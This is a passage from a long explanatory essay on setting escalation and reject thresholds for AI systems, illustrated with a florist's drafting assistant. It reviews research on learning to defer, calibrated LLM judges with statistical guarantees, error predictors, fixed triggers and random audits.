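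*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers "yes" if the probability is above 0.8. It answers the same way at 0.88 as at 0.96, so a somewhat inaccurate score still leads to the right action if it falls on the correct side of the threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, add that c should be below 0.5, because a machine that guessed at random would have an average loss of 0.5.

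*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule, which minimizes expected loss when the probabilities are exact, is no longer optimal when they contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. When the probabilities are estimates, Hendrickx and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds from the error rates observed on labelled examples. They also note that a single threshold assumes the score is equally reliable for every kind of case. A florist whose assistant is less reliable about condolences than about birthdays could set a threshold for each, but she would need rated examples of both.

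Chow's rule also gives every rejection the same penalty, no matter who handles the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced learning to defer, which trains a model to take account of how good the human decision-maker is. In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained this way was more accurate at every rate of deferral than one that had only learned to reject.

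Learning when to defer can be only slightly better than a rule based on confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) compared the two on pictures from 100 categories, with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time in some categories and guessed in the rest. Learning to defer beat the confidence rule by an average of 1.6 percentage points when the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories. Outside that range, the two did about equally well. A real florist might be similarly uneven, with a good sense of what her regular customers like but no better idea than the assistant of what strangers like.

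A simpler way to allow for the reviewer's mistakes is to include them in the threshold. If the florist's check leads to the right decision with probability r, escalating costs 5 minutes plus an expected (1 − r) × 20 minutes for her own errors. Setting this equal to the cost of sending the draft gives:

threshold = r − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for a small language model that hands work to a larger one, but it applies equally to a human reviewer. If the florist is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. The formula assumes that r is the same for every case, which is doubtful for tone because a joke that puzzles the assistant may puzzle the florist too.

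Shaikh also considers a model that can hand over before it has finished its answer. The effort of finishing then counts against continuing, so if finishing the draft would take the equivalent of one more minute, the florist's threshold would rise from 65% to 70%. However, this simple version ignores the chance that the next few words will settle the doubt, which can make it worth waiting.

### The thresholds that models use on their own

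A language model that can choose between acting and escalating has an implied threshold, even if nobody has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, which of two films a viewer would rate higher, and whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic.

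Each prompt included a rule of thumb and its accuracy, for example that a lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different accuracies, and took the implied threshold to be the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of its cases.

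The last column of the table applies the basic rule in reverse, giving the cost of an error, as a multiple of the cost of a review, that would make each threshold the right one.

| Model | Implied threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
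| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. The line is a rough summary because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

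None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompts didn't specify how bad an error is relative to a review. But a developer can change the threshold without noticing by switching models. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would turn a system that treats an error as being as bad as 11 reviews into one that treats it as being as bad as two. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

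The researchers also left out the accuracy figure and calculated the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. The implied accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But its implied accuracy ranged from 38 points too low for one group of loans to 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. With a threshold of 75%, an overestimate of 27 points would lead a system to act on judgements that are right only 48% of the time.

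### Telling a model what mistakes cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy stated in the prompt was below 75% or acted when it was above.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: correct decisions | GPT-5-mini: correct decisions |
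|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved substantially only when it was given the costs and had reasoning switched on. For GPT-5-mini, each helped on its own, and the two together helped most. The tests with Qwen's reasoning switched on used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 in the other tests.

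Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, did better still. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked answers that showed how to copy the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. In 12 tests, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as a review, the model made the correct decision every time in 11 and 98.3% of the time in the other. The perfect scores included those on film ratings, which had been left out of the training.

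When the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the same arithmetic with it. Even 84% overstates the model's ability. If an error is as bad as 50 reviews, the threshold is 98%, so any made-up figure in that range leads to escalation, which is nearly always right. If an error is only as bad as four reviews, the decision depends on the accuracy figure, and only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct. The model had learned the arithmetic but not how to tell when it was likely to be wrong. The florist's assistant would have the same problem, because its prompt can't include how often it is right about jokes for bereaved customers unless somebody has measured that.

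Other tests suggest that models respond poorly to stated penalties. *I-CALM* (2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer to a factual question, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. To maximize its score, a model should answer only when it is at least 70% sure, yet 41.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points should have pushed the threshold above 99%, but 42.5% were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had more effect, lowering the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. The model still wasn't maximizing its score, because abstaining now earned more than a right answer and it should have abstained every time.

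In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of response in ten models. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. On a set of very hard exam questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but it still answered most of them. At penalties of 10 or more, its choices matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

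The researchers then ignored the models' choices and applied the right threshold to their stated confidence. All ten models did better on these questions. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But the models were so overconfident that every score was still below zero, and each model would have done better by never answering.

GPT-5-mini probably did better in the escalation experiment because the prompt told it how accurate it was likely to be and asked separately whether to escalate. A developer shouldn't rely on a model to weigh costs if ordinary code can do it. The model can supply a confidence score for the code to compare with the threshold, so that any change in costs is applied exactly. None of these experiments tested politeness or formality, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues caution that models may behave differently where the penalty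 is subjective.

### What does a misjudged tone cost?

The florist can measure how long an apology takes, but it is harder to estimate the cost of hurting a customer who never complains. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company Zefr, estimated the costs of reviews and errors in content moderation. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying the reviewer's time by their hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an error from the revenue the company would lose if customers left. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

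The basic rule would then give a threshold of 36%. Bachar and colleagues instead tried thresholds between 35% and 70% on labelled examples and found that the one with the lowest cost was consistently near 50%. Their cost formula may explain part of the difference. It adds a cost for each error the system misses and subtracts one for each error it catches, which counts the same loss twice. With that formula, the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated score would be 68%. Choosing a threshold by testing can compensate for a biased score but not for a mistake in the costs.

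A company's losses also leave out the harm to its users. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, measured users' views directly. Participants saw 40 tweets along with decisions by a fictional social network, and said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. Half of them could use any number they liked, so that a reaction twice as strong would get a number twice as large. After rescaling, missed hate speech scored −28.08, a harmless post wrongly flagged as hateful scored −16.69, and a handover to a human moderator scored −4.82. (The paper's discussion says that users minded wrongful flagging more, but its figures show the opposite.)

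With these costs, the basic rule gives two thresholds:

to leave a post up: 1 − 4.82/28.08 = 83%

to flag it as hateful: 1 − 4.82/16.69 = 71%

Lammerts and colleagues calculated the best single confidence threshold for each of three hate speech classifiers. On posts similar to the training data, the best thresholds were between 79% and 83%, and the system handed over 20% to 32% of posts. On posts from another collection, they were between 96% and 99.9%, and the system handed over at least 98%. Both tests used the same penalties, but the classifiers made more high-confidence mistakes on the unfamiliar posts. Similarly, a threshold that a florist sets using birthday messages could be far too low for condolences.

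Those results include only the penalties for errors and handovers. Participants also gave positive scores to correct decisions, and when the researchers included them, handing over nothing was the best policy in five of six tests. That result is misleading, because the scoring gave handovers no credit for the correct decisions moderators would usually then make.

Participants also disagreed about how bad a handover is. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.92 for missed hate speech and −0.31 for handovers. Some users may find a human check reassuring while others see it as a delay, so the answer can depend on which users are asked.

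A rough estimate of the time lost to a mistake can still be useful. If the florist thinks a misjudged reply would lose her between 10 and 40 minutes, the threshold for a five-minute check is between 50% and 87.5%. She can send drafts that score above 87.5% and check those below 50%, so she needs a more precise estimate only for the drafts in between. The loss is also likely to vary, since a bad joke does more damage in a condolence letter than in a birthday card. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their fixed costs leave out this variation.

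Instead of putting a price on mistakes, the florist can limit errors or handovers. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems that decide as many cases as possible within a chosen error rate, or make as few errors as possible within a chosen number of handovers. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits handovers separately for each of two classes. With a limit, the florist doesn't have to put a price on hurt feelings, but still has to decide how many hurt customers are too many.

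### When people would disagree

The basic rule assumes that a review can find the right answer. Suppose 60% of customers would welcome a joke, and the assistant, knowing nothing else about this customer, estimates a 60% chance that this one would. If an unwelcome joke loses 20 minutes, sending it loses 8 minutes on average, so a five-minute check looks worthwhile.

Whether 60% is low enough to hand the draft over depends on what the florist knows. If she knows the customer well enough to be right 95% of the time, the threshold is 95% − 25% = 70%, and she should check the draft. If she knows no more than the assistant, she will be right 60% of the time, so the threshold is 35% and a check would waste her five minutes. The assistant's confidence is the same in both cases, so the system can't decide from that score alone. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues more generally that the priority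 of a review should depend on whether a reviewer can help, as well as on the chance of an error, its impact and the cost of checking.

The score also has to be the probability that this particular customer would accept the joke. A model's confidence that most customers would accept it could exceed any threshold, even when this customer is unlikely to.

Models may escalate disputed questions without any calculation of this kind. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of them, whether or not the prompt included an accuracy figure. The researchers interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer. The models could also have been reacting to the mention of deaths, in which case the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a disputed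 joke.

If nobody can find out how the customer would react, the best choice may be to soften the joke. Using the earlier losses of 10 for giving offence and 4 for needless softening, a 40% chance of offence gives an expected loss of 4 for sending the joke and 2.4 for softening it. Asking the florist to review it adds a loss of 1, and if she learns nothing from the review, she still has to choose between sending and softening, so the total is at least 3.4. The assistant should therefore soften the draft without asking her. If she would rather take the risk to preserve the shop's character, she can set that as a rule once instead of reviewing every joke.

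## How can a system escalate well when the confidence score is unreliable?

A 75% threshold is little use to the florist if drafts that score 75% are right anywhere between 40% and 90% of the time. She can instead choose the threshold by comparing the assistant's judgements with people's, train a second model to predict the assistant's mistakes, or escalate for reasons other than confidence, such as a customer asking for a person.

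### Confidence from simulated annotators

A score can be useful without being calibrated. If people agree with 90% of the judgements that score above 0.97, then 0.97 is a workable threshold for 90% agreement, even if the score was meant to indicate 97%. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this idea in a procedure with a statistical guarantee. A language model judge reads two texts and predicts which one most people would prefer. The florist's assistant could compare a wry draft with a plain one in the same way.

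The better the score separates good judgements from bad ones, the more cases the judge can decide. Jung and colleagues therefore designed a score of their own, called simulated annotators:

1. The researchers take five people who have already chosen between some pairs of texts.
2. A prompt shows the judge five of one person's choices and asks it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. The system reads the probability of each answer.
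3. The system does this for all five people and averages the probabilities.
4. The answer with the higher average becomes the judgement, and the average becomes its confidence score.

Suppose the five prompts give the wry draft probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.65. The assistant averages them and picks the wry draft with a confidence of 0.70. The third simulated person, who seems to dislike jokes, lowers the score.

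The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared.

| Judge | Signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| Mistral-7B | Stated confidence | 0.414 | 0.490 |
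| Mistral-7B | Simulated annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 |

The method's name somewhat overstates the importance of imitating particular people. With coin tosses in place of people's real choices, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error was still only 0.113, so most of the improvement came from averaging over several different prompts. A florist who has no record of individual customers' tastes could therefore still get most of the benefit.

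### The test that sets the threshold

The next step requires a calibration set, a collection of cases with human verdicts that the system uses only to choose the threshold. Suppose the florist asks a panel to choose between two drafts for each of 300 past messages. She wants the assistant to agree with the panel's majority at least 90% of the time, and she accepts a 10% risk, called the error level, that the chosen threshold will miss this target.

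For each possible threshold, the system counts the drafts that score above it (n) and how often the assistant disagreed with the panel on them (k). It then works out how likely so few disagreements would be if the true rate were exactly 10%:

P(k or fewer disagreements) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of n. A threshold passes if the result is below 10%. The system tests a strict threshold first, then progressively lower ones until one fails.

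| Threshold | Cases accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Probability if the true rate were 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.080 | Pass |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 0.058 | Pass |
| 85% | 160 | 12 | 7.5% | 0.179 | Fail |

The florist would use 90%, the last threshold to pass. At 85% the observed disagreement rate of 7.5% looks good enough, but a judge with a true rate of 10% would show 7.5% or less in about 18% of samples. If the judge had disagreed with people on six of the 100 cases instead of five, the probability in the second row would have been 0.117, and the 90% threshold would have failed too.

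A larger calibration set of human ratings lets the assistant decide more cases on its own for the same promised agreement. With 100 accepted cases, the test allows 5 disagreements (5%), but with 1,000 it allows 87 (8.7%). A threshold that accepts fewer than 22 cases can't pass even with no disagreements, because 0.9²¹ is 0.11, so the search has to start at a threshold with at least 22 cases above it.

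The guarantee applies to the accepted cases as a whole. If 90% of them are birthday messages with 95% agreement and 10% are condolences with 50% agreement, overall agreement is 90.5%, which meets the florist's target even though half the judgements about condolences are wrong. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the majority, so an accepted joke may still offend a large minority.

### A cascade from cheap to strong judges

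Jung and colleagues use several judges in a row. A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the system abstains, and a person can take over. The researchers set each judge's threshold using only the calibration cases that earlier judges passed on, and they divide the error level among the judges. If the total is 10% and there are three judges, each gets 3.3%. Under that stricter test, the florist could tolerate only 4 disagreements in 100 cases instead of 5.

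The experiments used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, all of which are now old models. The researchers randomly split each dataset into a calibration set and a test set 1,000 times. The success rate is the share of splits in which the accepted judgements met the target. With an error level of 10%, it should be about 90% or higher.

| Dataset and target agreement | GPT-4-turbo, threshold set equal to the target: coverage / success | GPT-4-turbo, threshold set from observed agreement: coverage / success | Cascade with the test: coverage / success |
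|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries), 90% | 90% / 42% | 58% / 48% | 56% / 91% |
| Chatbot Arena (chatbot answers), 85% | 95% / 0.1% | 61% / 54% | 63% / 91% |
| Auto-J (a test set for judges), 80% | 72% / 2% | 43% / 57% | 43% / 90% |

Trusting the raw confidence score almost never worked on Chatbot Arena. Choosing the threshold from the observed agreement, without the statistical test, worked about half the time, as expected from a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample. Adding the test roughly doubled that approach's reliability and barely reduced coverage. Still, between 37% and 57% of cases remained undecided, so a system with these targets would need a lot of human help.

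Jung and colleagues report that the cascade costs up to 40% less than GPT-4 without abstention when both use the same number of simulated annotators. Compared with asking GPT-4 once, however, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much with five simulated annotators and 0.66 times as much with one. Using one instead of five reduced coverage on Chatbot Arena only from 63.2% to 60.9%, so one looks like the better value for most uses.

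Lowering the agreement target to 80% saves more money. At that target, the cascade with a single simulated annotator decided 78% of cases for about a fifth of the cost of GPT-4, and a cascade without GPT-4 decided 68% for about an eighth. Both cascades met the target in just over 90% of splits, compared with 14% when GPT-4 judged every case.

People also disagreed somewhat more about the cases that the cascade declined. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human verdicts on each of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on the pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 82% on the ones it declined. The difference is statistically clear but small, so declining a case is weak evidence that people would disagree about it.

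### New cases must resemble the old ones

The guarantee from calibration is proven only for new cases that come from the same source as the rated ones, in the same proportions. A calibration set of birthday messages therefore gives no guarantee for condolences.

Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by dividing Chatbot Arena so that the calibration and test sets contained answers from different chatbots. At a target of 85%, the success rate was still 91%, though coverage fell from 63% to 55%. This is encouraging for a florist who changes the model that writes her drafts. But the questions still came from the same site and the same kind of user, so the test provides little evidence about a change of subject or customer.

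There is also evidence against reusing human ratings too freely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when a judge's errors are measured once and the result is applied to answers from several models. Even moderate differences in how the judge performs across those models can distort the estimated accuracy of each one, and distort comparisons between them even more. The paper doesn't test thresholds, but the florist would still be wise to have people rate some drafts from any new model before relying on her old threshold.

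### When there are more than two drafts

Searching for a threshold works best when higher confidence reliably means higher agreement. This is roughly true when a judge chooses between two texts, but Li, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (August 2026) that the relationship weakens when the judge has to pick the best of many.

One test of confidence scores compared agreement at 20 thresholds and measured the share of threshold pairs in which the stricter one gave lower agreement. A share of 0 means a stricter threshold never gave lower agreement, and about 0.5 means the order is random. For the open model Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, the share rose from 0.14 with 5 candidates to 0.24 with 10 and 0.34 with 20. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, it rose from 0.24 to 0.46, at which point confidence was almost useless for predicting agreement.

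Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the judge has to spread its probability over more options. The scores probably fall by different amounts in different cases, which would change their order. For example, if three of twenty drafts are excellent and nearly identical, the judge may give each only 30%, though choosing any of them would be sound. In another case, it may give 60% to a flashy but bad draft.

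Their repair has two stages. The first picks a shortlist:

1. For each case in the calibration set, the system notes where the judge ranked the draft that people preferred.
2. It finds the shortlist length that would have included people's favourite about 90% of the time. With 99 rated cases, it sorts the ranks from best to worst and takes the 90th. If that is 3, every shortlist has three drafts.

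In the second stage, the judge chooses from the shortlist. Confidence is now the gap between its first and second choices, and the system sets a threshold for this gap using the same test as before. If the target is 90% agreement at each stage, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

With ten candidates and a target of 81%, the strongest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people on only 54% to 60% of cases when it had to decide all of them. The table shows results for the summaries, with both methods using the gap to measure confidence.

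| Judge | One stage: coverage / success | Two stages: coverage / success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35% / 63% | 45% / 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50% / 73% | 64% / 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% / 76% | 70% / 97% |

As the number of candidates grew from 5 to 20, the one-stage success rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 82% to 50%, while the two-stage rate stayed above 90%. A cascade of three Qwen models of increasing size decided 78% of cases with two stages, compared with 64% for the largest model alone, and met the target in 93% of splits.

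The explanation for the one-stage failures is less convincing than the repair. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that the guarantee breaks because confidence no longer tracks agreement. But a search that stops at the first failed test can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. A scrambled order should therefore make the search stop early and leave more cases undecided, without making the threshold unsafe. Some of the shortfall may come from how the paper measures success. The paper uses half the cases to set the threshold and the other half to check it, so the second half can miss the target by bad luck even when the threshold is sound.

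The two-stage method also assumes that a wider gap makes it more likely that people's favourite is on the shortlist. The researchers checked this on their data but can't prove it for other data. The method's combined guarantee is also cautious, and actual agreement was usually several points above the 81% target, which helps the success rate. Still, the method was better than the one-stage method whatever the reason for its success rate, because it also decided more cases.

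A florist can avoid most of this by asking her assistant for two drafts instead of twenty.

### Training a second model to predict mistakes

A second model could learn from past cases how to combine signals that are each too unreliable to use alone. These might include the assistant's stated confidence, its token probabilities, which may be a little more reliable, and its occasional statements that it lacks information. Bachar and colleagues, whose estimates of review costs appeared in the discussion of thresholds, built such a predictor for content moderation.

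The main model first answers a question such as whether a post contains hate speech, using a single digit:

| Digit | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No |
| 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Inconclusive evidence: the content is unclear or lacks context |
| 3 | Inconclusive definition: the policy doesn't settle the case |

The system then collects several measurements, which the researchers call LLM performance predictors. Some come from the probabilities of the digits. If the model gives "yes" 0.7, "no" 0.2 and "inconclusive evidence" 0.1, the highest probability is 0.7 and the gap between the top two is 0.5. The entropy is 1.16 bits, as much uncertainty as an even split between about 2.2 answers. Other measurements are the model's stated confidence, both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five bands from "very low" to "very high", and whether the model chose one of the two inconclusive answers.

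Finally, a formula called ridge regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights that best predict whether the main model was right, with a penalty on large weights to keep the formula from relying too heavily on quirks of the training data. After a further correction for calibration, the result is a probability that the answer is right, which the system compares with its threshold. When the main model gives an inconclusive answer, the system also makes it choose yes or no, so that there is an answer to mark as right or wrong.

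Bachar and colleagues tested this on 1,680 English texts from a moderation dataset published by OpenAI and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares the trained predictor with the best of three measures taken directly from the digit probabilities, using the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Main model | Texts: best single measure | Texts: predictor | Videos: best single measure | Videos: predictor |
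|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

On texts the predictor was always at least slightly better, and much better for GPT-4o-mini. On videos it was worse for four of these seven models, and very slightly worse for two others tested only on videos. The video test sets contained just 45 mistakes each, so small differences there mean little. The amount of training data may also matter, since the predictor had about 3,500 examples for texts and 800 for videos. A developer who has token probabilities and a strong model may gain almost nothing from the extra work.

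### Labels that give a reason for the doubt

The two inconclusive answers are more useful than a bare number because they correspond to two of the sources of doubt described at the start, missing context and an unclear rule. If the florist's assistant flags a case as not covered by her policy on humour, she knows to improve the policy.

However, there is no digit for human disagreement, which can remain even when the content and the policy are both clear. A developer working on tone would probably want to add a label such as "people would disagree", but it would probably need checking because the models estimate such disagreement poorly.

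The models also used the inconclusive answers in fewer than 5% of cases, but Bachar and colleagues found that removing them from the predictor raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models. They don't report whether human moderators agreed with the models' reasons, so a developer should treat "inconclusive definition" as a hint that the policy has a gap, and check that it does before rewriting the policy.

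The researchers tried chain-of-thought prompts, which required exactly three steps of reasoning before the answer. These prompts inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration, so the researchers left them out of the reported results and give no figures for the effect. This fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning can make token probabilities far too high. Reasoning did help the models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, but there the prompt stated the accuracy and the cost of a mistake. Reasoning can therefore help a model use a probability it is given and still distort the probabilities that a system reads from its answer.

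### How much did the predictor save?

Bachar and colleagues report that, for GPT-4o-mini on texts, trusting every answer cost $127, escalating by the best single measure cost $132, and escalating with the predictor cost $38. Most of the authors work for Zefr, which is a reason to check these figures, and they fail the check.

The $38 total is too low because of the double counting in the cost formula, noted earlier. The test set had 135 mistakes, and trusting every answer cost $127, or $0.94 per mistake. A review costs 0.64 times as much, or $0.60. The predictor sent 148 answers for review, so the reviews cost $89 before adding the cost of any mistakes it missed.

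The published F1 scores imply that the predictor caught about 100 of the 135 mistakes. The corrected totals are then roughly:

| Policy | Reviews | Mistakes missed | Reported total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 135 | $127 | $127 |
| Escalate by best single measure | 331 | 22 | $132 | $219 |
| Escalate by predictor | 148 | 35 | $38 | $122 |

The predictor is still far cheaper than the single measure, because it finds nearly as many mistakes with fewer than half the reviews. But it saves only about 4% compared with no review, whereas the reported figures imply a saving of 70%. A longer version of the paper reports 150 mistakes instead of 135, which would raise the saving to about 7%.

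Bachar and colleagues cite a table in the longer version as evidence that their results don't depend on the exact ratio of review cost to mistake cost. For GPT-4o-mini, the table gives a relative cost of 78 when a review costs 0.4 times as much as a mistake, 38 at 0.64 times and 178 at 0.9 times. The system makes the same decisions in all three cases, so raising the cost of a review can only raise the relative cost. The drop from 78 to 38 must therefore be an error, and the table can't support their claim.

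The predictor can still be useful. Escalation saves little time here because reviews take so long relative to the time lost to mistakes. For the florist, where a check takes 5 minutes and a mistake takes 20, the same decisions would take about 24 hours in total, compared with 45 hours for trusting every answer.

A trained predictor also works well with a tested threshold, because the test can be applied to any confidence score. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) used a trained confidence score in Jung and colleagues' cascade, with a target of 85%, and the combination had the highest success rates on all four datasets tested. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value and setting the threshold at 85% never met the target on two of them. The combination is probably the best choice for a developer with thousands of rated cases. A florist with a few hundred should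 skip the predictor and use her ratings to set the threshold.

### Triggers that need no confidence score

Both methods depend on rated cases, and both can fail on new kinds of cases. A system can also use fixed rules that escalate based on facts it can observe directly, but there is much less evidence for these rules. Jung et al. and Bachar et al. tested only escalation by score, using stored data rather than live customers. The case for fixed rules rests mostly on simple arithmetic, so a developer should measure how well they work before relying on them.

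**Topic and stakes.** The basic rule for when to check a message also works for groups of messages. If a check takes the florist five minutes and a mistake takes up 20, she should check every condolence message, whatever its score, once the assistant gets more than 25% of them wrong. If a mistake at a funeral takes up an hour instead, she should check them all once the error rate is above 5/60, or about 8%. She needs only a rough error rate for the group, which is much easier to estimate than the chance of a mistake in one message.

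The system still has to recognise the group. Where it has reliable records about a case, they make better triggers than words in the message. A filter for words like "died" or "bereavement" would miss the customer who wrote that Dad was late for everything, but the order record would catch her because it shows that the flowers were for a funeral. Word filters also flag messages they shouldn't, as the Reddit bot did with "europoor".

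**Irreversibility.** A system can escalate any action that can't be undone, whatever its confidence score. The florist can apologize for a clumsy email, but she can't correct the card on a wreath after the funeral, so she could require that a person read every card before it is printed. This rule is easy to apply correctly because it depends only on what the system is about to do. It also limits the damage from a badly calibrated score, because the mistakes that get through are ones she can still repair. If most of a system's actions are irreversible, the rule would require too much review, and she would have to limit it to the most harmful ones.

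If a customer asks to speak to a person, the system can escalate without estimating whether its own reply would suit her. Lammerts and colleagues found that users disagree widely about how bad a handover is, but a customer who asks for one has made her own view clear. Such requests can be hard to detect. "Is anyone actually there?" may be a request, a complaint or a joke, and a model that misreads tone may misread this as well. A button marked "talk to a person" avoids the problem.

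**Repeated failure.** A customer who rewords the same complaint is showing that the last reply didn't work. Suppose the assistant handles 90% of customers well, satisfying them with any given reply 90% of the time, and handles the other 10% badly, satisfying them only 20% of the time. The chance that its next reply will succeed falls quickly:

| Failed replies so far | Chance that this is a customer it handles badly | Chance that the next reply succeeds |
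|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 83% |
| 1 | 47% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 29% |

With a threshold of 75%, the assistant should hand over after one failure. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever some customers are much harder for the assistant than others. The rule cannot prevent the first bad reply, and it does not help when an offended customer leaves without saying anything.

### Random audits

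A confident mistake about an ordinary birthday message sets off none of these triggers. The only way to find such mistakes is to check some replies that the system did not escalate. In a random audit, a person reviews a random sample of these replies.

Audits prevent few mistakes themselves. If the florist checks 5% of the replies that the assistant would have sent unchecked, she catches about 5% of the bad ones. Their value is in measurement. If a share e of the replies is bad, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is:

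1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Auditing 50 replies gives her a 92% chance of finding at least one bad reply if 5% are bad, but only a 39% chance if 1% are. If she audits 59 replies and all are fine, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rest are bad. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are bad, she would need about 300 replies, all fine. Audits are therefore a good way to catch frequent failures but a poor way to find rare disasters. Rules about topic and irreversibility are a better defence against rare disasters.

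Without audits, failures in escalation can also go unnoticed. If people review only the cases with low scores, nobody learns whether the high scores are still reliable. On the central bank's minutes, only human labels revealed the harm that the confidence filter had done.

The florist doesn't have to sample every kind of message equally. Say the assistant would send 1,000 replies unchecked, 40 of them condolences. She checks 30 condolences and finds 6 bad ones, then checks 30 of the other 960 and finds 1. Pooling the two samples would suggest that 12% of all replies are bad. Weighting each by the size of its group gives the right estimate:

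(40 × 6/30 + 960 × 1/30) / 1,000 = 4%

She now knows that about one condolence in five goes wrong. A simple sample of 60 would have contained only two or three condolences, too few to estimate that rate well. The estimate for the other messages is rough because it rests on a single mistake.

Audited replies can also go into the next calibration set, so that the threshold reflects the messages customers are currently sending. If she samples some kinds of message more heavily than others, she should set a separate threshold for each kind, because the binomial test assumes that every case was equally likely to be picked.

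## What should the system do instead of answering as usual?

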